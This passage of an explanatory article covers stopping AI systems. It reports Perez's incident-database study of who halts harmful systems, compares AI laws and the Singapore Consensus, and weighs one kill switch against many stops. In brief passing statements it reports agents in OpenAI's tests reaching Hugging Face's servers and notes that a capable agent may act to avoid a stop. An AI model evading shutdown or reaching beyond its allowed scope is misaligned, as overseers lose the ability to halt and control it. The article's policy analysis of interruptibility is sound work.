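| A court ordered a stop | 41 | 3% |
| A platform or cloud provider cut the system off | 34 | 3% |
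| A technical cutoff acted inside the system | 32 | 3% |

Nobody stopped the system in 972 cases, or 80 per cent. Withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. For example, in 2016 a security robot in a Californian shopping centre ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The centre took its robots out of service within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop.

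When a system was stopped, an institution usually stopped it. In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day after it began producing racist messages. In 2019, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after its flight-control software contributed to two crashes. Built-in cutoffs, which people imagine when they hear "kill switch", were the least common kind of stop.

Legal authority was the missing element in four out of five of the 632 cases where a stop was possible but absent. Among systems that act with little supervision, the technology was missing instead, in 30 of 35 cases. Of those 30 systems, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software agents, which is too few to support a general claim about programs like OpenClaw.

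The study has other limits, most of which Perez acknowledges. The database contains reported failures, so a stop that quietly prevented harm is unlikely to appear in it, and the true share of dangerous situations in which somebody intervenes could be far above 20 per cent. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80 per cent of cases, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60 per cent, which corresponds to 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder or more serious cases on which both models had agreed, and changed the answer in five.

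The large share of legal gaps depends partly on Perez's decision to treat harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as lacking a legal remedy. He also recorded that reliable screening of such content is not technically feasible, so another researcher could reasonably have counted many of these cases as technical gaps. The finding that no incident was impossible to stop is weaker than it seems, because "possible" includes stops that would have needed technology that did not yet exist.

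The data end in May 2026, before either of the summer's stops.

### What the law provides

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven of them, from the European Union, California, China, South Korea and Vietnam, contain a binding requirement to stop something or to make stopping possible. Most of these requirements apply to a service or its use rather than the system behind it. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a safe state, but no public authority may use it.

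South Korea comes closer to giving the state an emergency stop. The head of any central government agency can require an operator to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, unless the operator has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts this would work in practice, because the power is spread across the government and no organisation exists to exercise it. Vietnam's 2025 law is the most complete on who must act. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can also require a suspension.

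None of the forty documents fully explains how several parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when operation may resume. All three questions mattered in July. In their policies, the large developers promise to delay or withhold models, but according to Perez none of these policies provides for halting a model already running. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is in a separate document, its incident response plan.

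Neither summer stop relied on a law written for AI. The government used export controls, and Hugging Face defended its own computers.

### One switch or several

Perez wants the law to require a working stop at every point where somebody can halt an agentic system. He would also create a public emergency power over infrastructure such as cloud computing, and give regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence they need. Because any stop can fail, he proposes backup channels and measures to contain and repair the damage. In July, the emergency power could have let an authority halt the attacking computers if someone had traced them.

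More stops also create more opportunities for misuse. In the June dispute, the government already had, in effect, the power to halt AI systems, and used it on evidence that the company and several outside experts thought weak. Perez accepts that the law has to weigh stopping too much against stopping too little. An emergency power over a cloud provider would need particular care, because one customer's agents may share computers with unrelated services.

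Bengio and colleagues' *Singapore Consensus*, which lists interruptibility among its principles for managing agents, also says that no single party can do everything. It divides the work among developers, the organisations that deploy agents, cloud providers and open-source projects. The principles are not binding. Another of them, traceable identity, addresses the problem Hugging Face had in finding the source of the attack, but it would not have been enough alone, because an intruder using somebody else's credentials does not present its own identity.

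The opposite approach is a single switch. In July 2026 the US Congress received a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. Perez reported in early October that Congress had enacted no general power to stop AI systems. He objects to the phrase "kill switch" because it makes a question about authority and evidence sound like a question about wiring.

When only one company hosts a model, it has something close to a single switch for stopping it. Anthropic took Fable 5 away from all its users in an evening. But it could not have recalled a model if people had already downloaded the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that freely downloadable models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so withdrawing a hosted model may remove a dangerous ability only for that long. Outsiders also cannot easily verify that a company has deleted every copy. Jobs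 that an agent has already passed to other services may continue after the model goes offline, and a capable agent may act to avoid the stop.

| Position | Closest rule for machines | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Perez: a stop at every point of control, with a public emergency power | Emergency stop buttons wherever the risk assessment requires them | Each button normally stops the whole machine, while each of these stops halts only a part |
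| Singapore Consensus: interruptibility as one of ten shared principles | The emergency stop as a backup to other protective measures | Machinery law assigns binding duties, while the principles are voluntary |
| A single kill switch, as in the title of the US bill | One button that stops the entire machine by default | One designer controls the machine's circuit, while several companies control parts of an AI system |
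| Doubts that a single switch can exist | A marked span of control for each button | A machine's spans are fixed and visible, while an agent's reach can grow as it runs |

The last difference is the hardest to remove. The integrator of a robot cell has to work out which machines must stop together, and can do so by walking round the cell with a list. A list of the services connected to OpenAI's tests would not have included Hugging Face's servers, because no person had connected them. OpenAI could only have limited in advance what the agents could reach, and made sure it could halt all of them at their source.
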